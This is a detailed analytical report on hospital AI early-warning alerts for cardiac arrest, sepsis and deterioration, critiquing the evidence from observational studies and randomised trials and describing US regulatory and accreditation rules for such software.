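DeepCARS, a deep-learning model made by the South Korean company VUNO, predicts cardiac arrest on the wards using only heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. Park, Kim and colleagues tested it for a year at Inha University Hospital in Incheon (*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2026). VUNO employees were among the researchers.

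All clinical staff at Inha could see the score beside the patient's vital signs, and a score of 95 triggered an alert. The response team of five intensive care doctors and five nurses reviewed patients with alerts and advised the ward, whose doctors could decline the advice. The team worked only on weekdays from 7 am to 6 pm, or about a third of the week.

Park and colleagues divided 2,906 patients with alerts by whether staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours. Their trial had no group without alerts.

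| | Staff acted within 24 hours (1,409) | Staff did not act (1,497) | Adjusted risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest on the ward | 15 (1.06%) | 31 (2.07%) | 0.54 (0.20 to 0.88) |
| Death in hospital | 24 (1.70%) | 41 (2.74%) | 0.65 (0.32 to 0.98) |

These figures compare patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they didn't, so they don't measure the effect of the alert itself. This grouping can also make a useless response look effective, because a patient has to survive long enough to receive it. Suppose 1,000 patients have alerts and 20 will have a cardiac arrest whatever staff do, 10 of them before anyone arrives. Staff then reach half of the other 990 patients. The group they reach has 495 patients and 5 arrests (1%), while the rest have 505 patients and 15 arrests (3%).

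The error would be smaller if the researchers counted resuscitation itself as acting on the alert. Their survival curves have a related flaw, because they measure time from the response for one group and from the alert for the other. Matching patients on their characteristics at admission gave similar results, but it can't correct an error in how the groups were defined. The researchers also note that many patients in the second group were admitted when the response team was off duty and fewer staff were available.

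Park and colleagues found about ten times as many bad outcomes when staff acted after 20 to 24 hours as when they acted within four. Delay may well be dangerous, but in some of the late cases staff were probably reacting to a patient who had already become much worse.

Jang and colleagues saw almost the opposite pattern in Busan during the doctors' dispute. The software there texted the attending doctor and the ward's nursing station at the same time, and the hospital expected the doctor to assess the patient. Of the 489 alerts that doctors acted on, 181 led only to a specialist consultation, 114 to a transfer to intensive care and 194 to a formal decision to forgo life-sustaining treatment.

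Of the 489 patients, 187 died (38.2%), compared with 6 of the 341 whom doctors only observed (1.8%). The paper's abstract gives different percentages, but the ones here match the counts. Patients with a response died about 20 times as often as the others in Busan, but less often in Incheon. Doctors in Busan had picked out the sickest patients, so this kind of comparison can make the same software appear to either reduce or increase deaths.

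Decisions to forgo treatment may also have affected the Incheon results. Park and colleagues excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, and only 2.2% of their patients with alerts died, compared with 23% in Busan. If a doctor responded to an alert by agreeing such an order with the family and the patient then died, the trial may not have counted the death. Such a conversation can still be a good result of an alert if it spares a dying patient unwanted treatment. At Kaiser, fewer patients died without a palliative care referral after the system went live.

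The response team's hours also matter, because about 68% of the alerts in Busan came outside normal working hours, when a weekday team like Inha's would have been off duty.

### VitalCare in a hospital without a response team

VitalCare is the AITRICS product that includes VC-MAES, the deep-learning model from the Yongin study of alert caps. The model uses a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a series of readings both forwards and backwards. In *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients at Risk*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2025) studied VitalCare at a hospital in Jeonju that had no rapid response team. Staff could view each patient's scores and past alarms on a web page, and they decided how to use them. AITRICS employees took part in the study.

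Emergency calls for resuscitation fell 25%, from an average of 10.57 per 1,000 patients in 2019–2022 to 7.93 in 2023. VitalCare started only in March 2023, so the 2023 figure would understate its effect. But the earlier years included the worst of the pandemic, which may have raised the number of arrests.

The researchers also compared the winter before staff used VitalCare with the following winter:

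| | Silent period | Following winter |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned moves to intensive care per 1,000 admissions | 69.4 | 60.7 |
| Deaths per 1,000 admissions | 19.7 | 16.8 |
| New order within two hours of a first moderate alarm on the ward | 24% | 31% |
| New oxygen order within two hours of a first high alarm on the ward | 4% | 18% |

The difference in deaths was not statistically significant. The paper reports p = 0.03 for transfers to intensive care, which appears to come from a one-tailed test for improvement only. The usual two-tailed test gives about 0.06.

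The orders are more informative because they show that staff treated patients differently soon after an alarm, which Kaiser's study could not show. But the hospital may have changed its ordering habits for other reasons, and this study had no comparison hospital to rule that out.

### A randomised trial of DeepCARS

A better test of a deep-learning alert is under way at four South Korean university hospitals. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol for VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial of DeepCARS in which every hospital starts with usual care and switches to the alert at a randomly assigned time.

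Under usual care, hospitals use an older score such as NEWS. After the switch, DeepCARS replaces that score, and each hospital's threshold is meant to produce about as many alerts as before. The existing response team reviews the patient and may advise the ward, but nobody has to follow the advice. DeepCARS also runs silently before the switch, so the researchers can identify high-risk patients the same way in both periods.

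The main outcome is cardiac arrest on the ward among patients who reach the threshold. The trial ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results for publication in 2027. The lead author works for VUNO, which also hosts the trial's data. The company's staff can't see the outcomes until the data are final, and independent statisticians will do the analysis.

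VITAL-MD should come closer than Kaiser's study to measuring the software's effect, because it adds no remote nurses and doesn't change the response team's procedures. But it will still combine the software with staff training, and with only four hospitals, an unrelated change at one could noticeably affect the result.

VITAL-MD may also be too small. The researchers calculated that they would need 7,002 high-risk patients, assuming that 6.7% would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and 4.0% with DeepCARS. In the Incheon trial, only 2.07% of the patients whose alerts got no response had an arrest. If arrests are that rare in VITAL-MD, it would need more than three times as many patients to detect the same proportional reduction. VITAL-MD doesn't exclude patients with do-not-resuscitate orders, so the 6.7% and 2.07% rates may not be directly comparable.

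The protocol requires that the four hospitals had never used DeepCARS, but Park and colleagues tested it at one of them, Inha, throughout 2023. Staff there had already spent a year learning what a high score meant, which could reduce the difference between the trial's two periods.

### Remote review or direct paging?

The two American programmes report similar benefits. Kaiser's relative reduction in 30-day deaths was 16%, and the New Jersey odds ratio implies a reduction of about 14% in hospital deaths. But the patients, outcomes and models differed, so we can't tell from these figures which arrangement is better. No study has compared them directly or isolated the reviewing nurse's contribution. Kaiser's two pilot hospitals had no remote nurses at first, but the main analysis excluded them because their procedures differed.

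An invented example shows what difference a reviewing nurse might make. Suppose 100 alerts arrive, 20 of them correct. The nurse spends 15 minutes on each chart and closes 60 of the false alerts and, by mistake, 2 of the correct ones. A bedside visit takes the response team 30 minutes.

| | Direct paging | Remote review first |
|---|---|---|
| Remote nurse's time | none | 25 hours |
| Bedside visits | 100 | 38 |
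| Response team's time | 50 hours | 19 hours |
| Share of visits to patients who are deteriorating | 20% | 47% |
| Deteriorating patients the team doesn't visit | 0 | 2 |

Total working time falls only from 50 hours to 44. The main gain is 31 more hours for the response team to spend on other patients, but two patients are missed and the rest are seen after a short delay. Direct paging would save less time if the team also checked charts before visiting, as may happen in New Jersey. A cap on alerts would also reduce the team's work, but by raising the threshold instead of adding a reviewer.

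The delay from a 15-minute review matters little when an alert gives up to 12 hours' warning, as Kaiser's does. It could matter much more when the threshold is so high that the patient is already very ill. In the Yale comparison by Edelson and colleagues, the Epic index gave a median warning of only one hour at its high threshold. Paging the response team directly makes more sense for alerts like these. A hospital could also use both approaches, with a remote nurse checking moderate scores and the response team receiving the highest ones immediately.

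**Staffing.** According to Kaiser Permanente, the remote nurses handle more than 16,000 alerts a year for 21 hospitals, or about two a day per hospital. At 15 minutes each, the first reviews would take about 11 hours a day for all 21 hospitals. The nurses also follow patients afterwards, so their workload is higher, but a small team can still cover many hospitals. A single hospital with its own reviewer on duty day and night would pay for a lot of idle time. Escobar acknowledges that many hospitals may not be able to copy this arrangement, though small hospitals could share a reviewer.

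Hospitals that use remote review also need a response team, because a remote nurse who identifies a deteriorating patient at 3 am needs someone to call. Kaiser has team nurses available at all hours.

A remote nurse has to judge from the chart alone whether a patient is in danger. The nurse can spot an implausible reading, a repeated alert or a problem that staff are already treating, but can't see that the patient looks grey or is struggling to speak. A response team can examine the patient and start treatment, but its critical-care staff are scarce and may have to leave another patient to respond.

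Who speaks to the doctor also matters. Sepsis Watch nurses phoned emergency physicians directly, whereas Kaiser's remote nurses call another nurse, who assesses the patient before speaking to the doctor. Kaiser's doctors therefore hear bedside findings, which are probably more persuasive than a score and a chart review.

Kaiser could test the reviewer's contribution by randomly sending some alerts to the remote nurse and others straight to the response team. To detect a difference in 30-day mortality between 16% and 14%, the trial would need about 5,000 patients in each group. With 16,000 alerts a year, Kaiser could probably recruit enough patients in less than a year. Escobar's team had neither the technical means nor the organisation's approval to randomise individual patients during the original launch, but wrote in 2020 that doing so had recently become feasible.

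## Results when ward and emergency staff receive the alert

Many hospitals have no remote nurse to check alerts, so the software sends each alert straight to the nurses and doctors treating the patient. These staff know the patient and can start treatment at once, but they also have other patients and may have already noticed or ruled out the problem. Some of these alerts appear to have reduced deaths, although the largest randomised trial with a favourable result tested decision trees rather than deep learning.

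### Before and after a launch

COMPOSER, the deep-learning sepsis model that gives no score for unfamiliar patients, began running in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego in December 2022. Every hour it estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis within four hours. If the risk is above the threshold, an alert listing the main reasons appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart. The nurse can reply that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will tell the doctor immediately. The alert then stays off for 8 to 12 hours, depending on the reply.

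Boussina and colleagues sent the alerts to nurses because nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at a time. Nurses received few alerts, about 235 a month or 1.65 per nurse, and closed only 5.9% of them without replying.

The researchers compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. They also used a statistical model to predict what would have happened without the alert, based on the earlier trend, the season, the number of visits, and the patients' ages and illnesses.

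| | Before launch | Predicted without the alert | Actual after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full sepsis bundle | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Received enough fluid on time, if in shock or with low blood pressure | 54.2% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Went to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

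The reported benefit is the difference between the last two columns: 1.9 percentage points lower mortality (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives, and 5.0 points higher bundle compliance. But mortality fell by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. The other 1.1 points are a rise that the statistical model predicted but that didn't happen. A rise was plausible, because the period after the launch ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. Still, the estimate of 22 lives depends heavily on that prediction.

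The estimated benefit also looks high for the number of alerts. The system sent about 1,120 alerts in 145 days. In earlier tests about a fifth of COMPOSER's alerts were correct, so about 225 of these would have been for patients with sepsis. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of those patients would have died without the alert, and the system would have had to save 22 of them. The flagged patients may have been sicker than average, or the launch may have made staff more alert to sepsis in all patients. Boussina and colleagues consider the second explanation possible, and they had spent six months preparing and training the nurses.

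The alert could also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis, because the study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, both of which doctors order. Sepsis cases rose from 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 after it, or about 110 extra patients over the 145 days. If those 110 were mild cases that doctors would not otherwise have treated as sepsis, and only two of them died, they would be enough to lower the death rate from 10.3% to 9.5%. Winter could also explain the extra cases. Patients in the two periods were about equally ill when their sepsis began, which counts against the extra cases being mild.

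Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two sites, an urban safety-net hospital, which treats people regardless of their ability to pay. Both emergency departments launched the alert, so neither could serve as a control. The researchers didn't study patients without sepsis, so nobody knows how many of them got antibiotics they didn't need.

A Toronto study of CHARTWatch did have a comparison group. CHARTWatch, which uses regression rather than deep learning, alerts doctors and nurses caring for general medicine patients at St. Michael's Hospital. Verma and colleagues (2024) found that deaths, excluding those of patients in palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6% after the launch (adjusted relative risk 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.00). On specialist wards that didn't use CHARTWatch, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. If deaths in general medicine would have fallen by as much as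 on those wards without the alert, it prevented about 3 deaths per 1,000 patients rather than 5, and the study was too small to distinguish that effect from chance.

### Comparing alerts by how staff responded

In San Diego, nurses replied to about 55% of alerts by saying they would tell the doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner when nurses gave this reply than when they closed the alert without replying. They think this could explain the lower death rate.

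The 20-hour figure is misleading because the comparison group, patients whose nurses closed the alert without replying, was so small. Patients whose nurses replied that treatment was already under way got antibiotics 19 hours sooner than this group, although those nurses had not promised to call anyone. Even patients whose nurses suspected no infection got antibiotics 13 hours sooner, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A more useful comparison is between patients whose nurses promised to tell the doctor and those whose nurses suspected no infection. The first group got antibiotics about 7 hours sooner, but much of that gap may have arisen because their sepsis was more obvious.

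TREWS is a machine-learning sepsis alert used at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. Doctors and other prescribers reply to each alert by confirming sepsis, dismissing the alert or pausing it until they know more. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of the 31,591 alerts sent over two years, 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. With most other systems, staff respond to only 6–45% of alerts unless the hospital assigns someone to respond.

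Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotics. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. Patients with confirmed alerts also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

As in the DeepCARS study in Incheon, every patient had an alert, so the comparison can at best show the benefit of responding quickly. It may not show even that, because doctors at these hospitals more often dismissed correct alerts when patients lacked the usual signs of sepsis or were severely ill in other ways. Such patients are harder to diagnose and treat with or without an alert. Staff were also less likely to evaluate an alert promptly after a day with many alerts, when care may have been slower overall. Statistical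 adjustment can correct for these differences only as far as the records capture them.

### What TREWS users wanted to know

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. None of them fully understood the model, and some wrongly thought it checked readings against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians didn't think knowing how it had scored a particular patient would change their decisions. The TREWS screen marked the most important readings with a star, but they had little time to explore features like this.

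They trusted the system for other reasons. They had seen it work on their own patients, colleagues recommended it, and they could question the developers and ask for changes. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients used to validate it resembled the doctor's own. These answers support both the view that validated alerts need no explanation and the view that each hospital should test an alert on its own patients.

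But TREWS alerts were unusually easy to check. At the clinicians' request, the developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, so a doctor could usually confirm the problem at the bedside. An earlier alert might give more time for treatment but leave the doctor unable to confirm the problem. The clinicians suggested that evidence from clinical trials, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert, would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared.

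The clinicians also valued what they learned from examining patients because, as one doctor said, the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Several worried that colleagues would stop making their own assessments, or that regulators would use such systems to impose treatment a doctor disagreed with. All 20 clinicians had used TREWS for at least six months, and its developers were among the researchers, so the interviews may underrepresent people who disliked it.

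### Comparing patients on either side of the threshold

A hospital can sometimes estimate an alert's effect without withholding it from anyone at random. Stanford researchers used one such method, regression discontinuity, to study alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index, the score RWJBarnabas uses to page its response teams. On four general medicine units, an alert prompted the patient's nurses and doctors to follow a shared procedure. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) reports the results.

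Suppose the threshold is 60. Patients who score 59 and 61 are almost equally ill, and a slightly different pulse reading could have put either one on the other side. Only the patient at 61 triggers an alert. The researchers plot the share of patients who have a bad outcome at each score, fit one line to the points below the threshold and another to the points above it, and measure the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

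effect = risk just above the threshold − risk just below it

If the line for scores below 60 reaches 34% at 60 and the line for higher scores starts at 24%, the alert appears to cut the risk by 10 percentage points. Without an alert, the risk should rise smoothly through 60, because nothing about the patients changes suddenly there.

At Stanford, the bad outcome was an escalation in care, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common among patients just above the threshold than among those just below it (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Patients' measured characteristics did not change abruptly at the threshold, which supports the assumption that the two groups were alike.

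The result applies only to patients near the threshold. Of 9,938 patients admitted to the four units, the main analysis used 963, with a median age of 76. The sickest patients all triggered alerts, so they couldn't be compared with similar patients without alerts. Staff may already have been worried about the sickest patients, and if so, the alert would have helped them less. The study also doesn't show what would happen if the hospital lowered the threshold far, because patients with much lower scores might gain little from an alert.

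Fewer escalations may not mean fewer patients deteriorated. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may no longer need to call the response team, even if the patient is just as ill. In New Jersey, where the same index pages the response team, calls to the team rose after launch. Either change could be good for patients, so a hospital comparing the two arrangements should count deaths and cardiac arrests separately from calls.

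### CONCERN, a score based on what nurses record

The largest randomised trial with a favourable result tested CONCERN, a system that learns from how nurses document their work. Nurses often check a patient more frequently when something seems wrong, before the vital signs are clearly abnormal. Rossetti (2025), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours although ward policy requires them only every six. Another nurse might withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 instead of the usual 90 or so.

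The model uses patterns in the previous 24 hours of records, including their timing, to estimate the risk of deterioration over the next 24. It uses many decision trees rather than a neural network. Each hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name on the list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can click the icon to see the factors behind the score and its recent trend. The system doesn't interrupt anyone, and the trial didn't change the hospitals' rules on when to call for help.

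A sepsis model that learns from doctors' orders may only reflect what the doctor already suspects. CONCERN is designed to pass on nurses' suspicions, which the doctor may not know about. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti describes the aim as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team".

In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units at four hospitals in two northeastern United States health systems to show the CONCERN score or continue with usual care. Each health system ran the trial for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

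| First event during the stay | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

NEJM Clinician calculates from the death rates that staff would need to use the score for 250 patients to prevent one death. Average stays were also shorter, at 158 hours compared with 173. Cardiac arrests did not differ significantly.

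These are very good results, but the trial counted only each patient's first event. If a patient developed sepsis on Monday and died on Thursday, the analysis included the sepsis but not the death. It also excluded deaths that followed an unplanned move to intensive care. The 0.55% and 0.95% therefore leave out many of the deaths that hospitals most want to prevent.

This matters because the score increased moves to intensive care. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more unplanned moves than expected in the group with the score. Some of the apparent benefit could have arisen because staff moved dying patients to intensive care and they died there instead. In the worst case, this happened to all 100 extra patients and the score saved nobody, but that is very unlikely, since many patients survive intensive care and an earlier move may help them. Finding out how much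 of the benefit arose this way requires a count of every death before discharge.

The trial randomised units, and patients often move between them, so a patient could spend part of their stay on a unit with the score and part on one without it. The researchers therefore assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. By chance, 12 of the 37 usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with 9 of the 37 units with the score. Patients in intensive care are more likely to die, so this probably exaggerated the difference between 0.55% and 0.95%. The hazard ratio is adjusted for intensive care and still shows a large reduction.

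The researchers had planned to compare whole units over time, but switched to comparing individual patients because so many patients moved between units. They had also planned to update the model every three months, in case nurses began to document differently once they knew a model was using their records. An interim check at the first health system showed no need for an update, so the trial used one version throughout. A hospital that adopts CONCERN should repeat that check, because if nurses respond to a yellow icon by taking readings more often, the extra readings could raise the score again even though the patient is no worse.

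### Trials that found little or no benefit

Other randomised trials have been less encouraging. Downing and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,123 Stanford patients who met the criteria for a severe sepsis alert to have the alert or not. Within three hours, doctors had ordered new antibiotics for 35% of patients with the alert and 37% of those without it. The trial was too small to rule out an effect on deaths. But an alert can hardly save lives unless it changes treatment, and the results make it unlikely that this one increased prompt antibiotic orders by more than about 4 percentage points.

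Another negative result comes from a stepped-wedge trial by Wong and colleagues (2024), cited in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026). A digital early warning system on the wards of several hospitals made no difference to intensive care admissions, length of stay or deaths over 12 months.

Some smaller trials did find benefits. Boussina and colleagues cite one with 142 patients in which a machine-learning sepsis alert reduced deaths and shortened stays, but a trial that small can easily exaggerate an effect. In another small trial they cite, patients who had Epic's sepsis alert spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai emergency department, 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% without it,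 according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*. This differs from Downing's result, perhaps because emergency patients have just arrived and fewer are already being treated.

*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to combine the trials. It covers 28 randomised trials of ways to monitor patients outside intensive care, and sorts the technologies into fixed rules, predictive models and continuous monitoring. The table shows the odds of each outcome compared with standard care.

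| | Death: odds ratio (95% credible interval) | Unplanned move to intensive care: odds ratio (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.91 (0.35 to 2.30) | 1.20 (0.56 to 2.59) |
| Predictive models | 1.22 (0.61 to 2.31) | 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52) |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 (0.36 to 1.29) | 0.70 (0.37 to 1.28) |

The intervals are so wide that predictive models could reduce the odds of death by more than a third or double them. Yin and colleagues have very low confidence in all these comparisons. They advise hospitals not to choose a system solely by the type or complexity of its algorithm, because results may also depend on the patients, how the alert reaches staff and how staff respond.

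The figures for deaths also leave out CONCERN, the largest favourable trial, because it reported hazard ratios, which Yin and colleagues did not combine with odds ratios. The figures rest on six trials with 13,716 observations, while CONCERN alone had more than 60,000. The estimate for predictive models is therefore not good evidence that CONCERN's result was wrong, but it shows how little a hospital can learn about deaths from the other trials.

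### Randomised trials of deep-learning alerts

The closest test of whether an opaque alert can save lives comes from Taiwan, but it used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, rather than vital signs and blood tests. A deep-learning model estimated each patient's risk of death from their ECG, and if the risk was high, the patient's doctor got a warning with the report. The alert was opaque because doctors can't retrace how a neural network estimates the risk of death from an ECG, even though they can read the ECG themselves.

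*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, gives the main results of this 2024 trial. The researchers randomised 15,965 patients from emergency or internal medicine departments, who were treated by 39 doctors. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one death prevented for every 140 patients. The difference came mainly from patients whose ECGs the model classed as high-risk (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). Only these patients triggered a warning, so a real effect should appear among them, and the researchers had planned this analysis in advance.

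The trial randomised patients rather than doctors, so the same doctor could treat patients in both groups. If the warnings made doctors more careful with everyone, the trial would have underestimated the benefit. But random assignment avoids the main problems with the San Diego study, because winter, staff training and other changes at the hospital would have affected both groups.

The trial is good evidence that doctors can use an opaque warning to help patients, but weaker evidence for an alert on a ward. An ECG is a single test, so the model doesn't produce a new score every hour or send repeat alerts about the same patient. The model's inputs also depend less on what doctors already suspect than those of a sepsis model that uses blood cultures and antibiotics, although a doctor may still have ordered the ECG out of concern.

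Another randomised trial of ECG alerts found no such benefit. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested a model for detecting a weakly pumping heart in hospital inpatients. At 30 days, 4.3% of patients in the alert group and 4.5% in the control group had died (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). The alert doesn't seem to have changed what doctors did, since about 17% of patients in each group had an echocardiogram, the ultrasound scan that would confirm the problem. The two groups also had similar rates among patients the model classed as high-risk.

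*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, a review of AI-read ECGs, found 11 prospective trials, so researchers have tested deep learning in live care more often for ECGs than for sepsis. No randomised trial of a deep-learning alert for sepsis or ward deterioration seems to have reported its effect on deaths. COMPOSER and VitalCare have only before-and-after results, and Boussina and colleagues call for randomised trials at several hospitals. VITAL-MD, the trial of DeepCARS, comes closest to such a trial, but its main outcome is cardiac arrest and a response team reviews the alerts.

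## What regulators and accreditors require

An American hospital can start using a deterioration alert before any trial has shown that it saves lives, and often before a regulator has reviewed it. A legal test that Congress wrote in 2016 mostly determines whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should review the alert first.

### The American test for decision-support software

The 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees it from FDA device rules. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four conditions that such software must meet:

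- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

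The FDA's recommendations for meeting the last condition are mostly about documentation, although the condition sounds like a legal requirement for inspectable models. The vendor should state who the software is for and what data it needs, and describe in plain language how the software was developed and validated. Staff should also be able to see when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. Duke's Model Facts sheet covered much of this for a neural network whose workings nobody could follow.

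The FDA also wants staff to have some idea of how the software reached its advice for a particular patient. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, which fails this condition partly because it doesn't show which variables most influenced its recommendations. A SHAP chart might meet the condition, but experiments have not shown that such charts help staff reject wrong alerts.

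### Why an urgent alert counts as a device

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, such as an urgent alert, can meet the independent-review condition for exemption, however well documented it is, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It also says that automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently.

Two of the FDA's examples of devices closely match hospital alerts. One analyses patients' medical information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional. The other checks hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration.

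The FDA's reasoning depends on how urgent the alert is, not on how opaque the model is, so replacing a neural network with an inspectable model would not exempt the alert from device regulation. On a strict reading, even software that calculates NEWS and sends an urgent alert could be a device, although a nurse can check the total in under a minute.

The guidance doesn't define "time-sensitive" in hours, but two of its examples help clarify the term. The FDA may decline to take enforcement action over software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event. If the software predicts that risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device. Kaiser's alert looks 12 hours ahead, so it would probably count as a device, even though its remote nurses have time to read the chart before calling anyone.

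### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. The main relaxation is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. This change doesn't cover urgent alerts, because they still fail the independent-review condition.

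The National Law Review reports that the FDA also removed most of the wording that automatically made time-critical software fail the condition about supporting decisions. The correction on 29 January deleted another reference to time-critical decisions. But the FDA still excludes urgent software, including sepsis and deterioration alerts, under the independent-review condition.

*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, calls the changes incremental.

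### Cleared and uncleared alerts

A few early warning systems have FDA authorisation. In 2024 the agency cleared eCART, the decision-tree system that beat NEWS in the Yale comparison, and authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk of sepsis from blood tests and other data.

The Epic Sepsis Model and the Epic Deterioration Index do not appear to have clearance, although many more hospitals use them. There seems to be no official explanation, but the way the law works makes this possible. A company decides whether its software meets the four conditions and doesn't have to ask the FDA first. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency chooses when to enforce the law. A vendor can also argue that staff can review the basis for an alert if the screen lists the main factors behind it, although the FDA's sepsis example makes that argument weak.

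Sepsis Watch is in a similar position, since its status as decision support is hard to reconcile with the current guidance.

Hospitals would still need to test a cleared product locally. To get clearance, a company usually has to show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market, but the right alert threshold can differ widely between hospitals, as it did for Epic's second version.

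### What record vendors must disclose

Another set of federal rules applies to Epic's models whether or not they are devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic record systems. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems.

Since the end of 2024, vendors of these systems have had to disclose "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the tool's developer and funder, its output, its intended uses, uses it is not meant for, and descriptions of the training and test data. Vendors must also disclose whether the tool uses particular demographic data. Users must be able to open a plain-language version from the record system, so a nurse could in principle read it after getting an alert. It would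 describe the model in general but not explain the patient's score.

ONC has proposed removing these "model card" requirements entirely in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a rule known as HTI-5 that was still a proposal in August 2026. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC's reasons include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal.

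ONC has a point about nurses, since no one has shown that reading a model card helps anyone judge a particular alert. But a hospital committee can use the card to decide whether to buy or keep a model, for example by checking whether the training data included patients like the hospital's own. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the current disclosure requirement covers tools supplied as part of certified systems. Without that requirement, hospitals would have to negotiate for the same information in their contracts.

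### The Joint Commission's guidance on local testing

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. This guidance is the closest American rules come to requiring each hospital to test an alert before using it. However, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, points out that it is voluntary.

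*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, lists what hospitals should do: test models on local data, ask vendors for model cards and data on bias, audit for bias regularly, train staff for their particular roles, and report safety problems confidentially to an independent body. If ONC's proposal goes through, vendors will no longer have to produce model cards.

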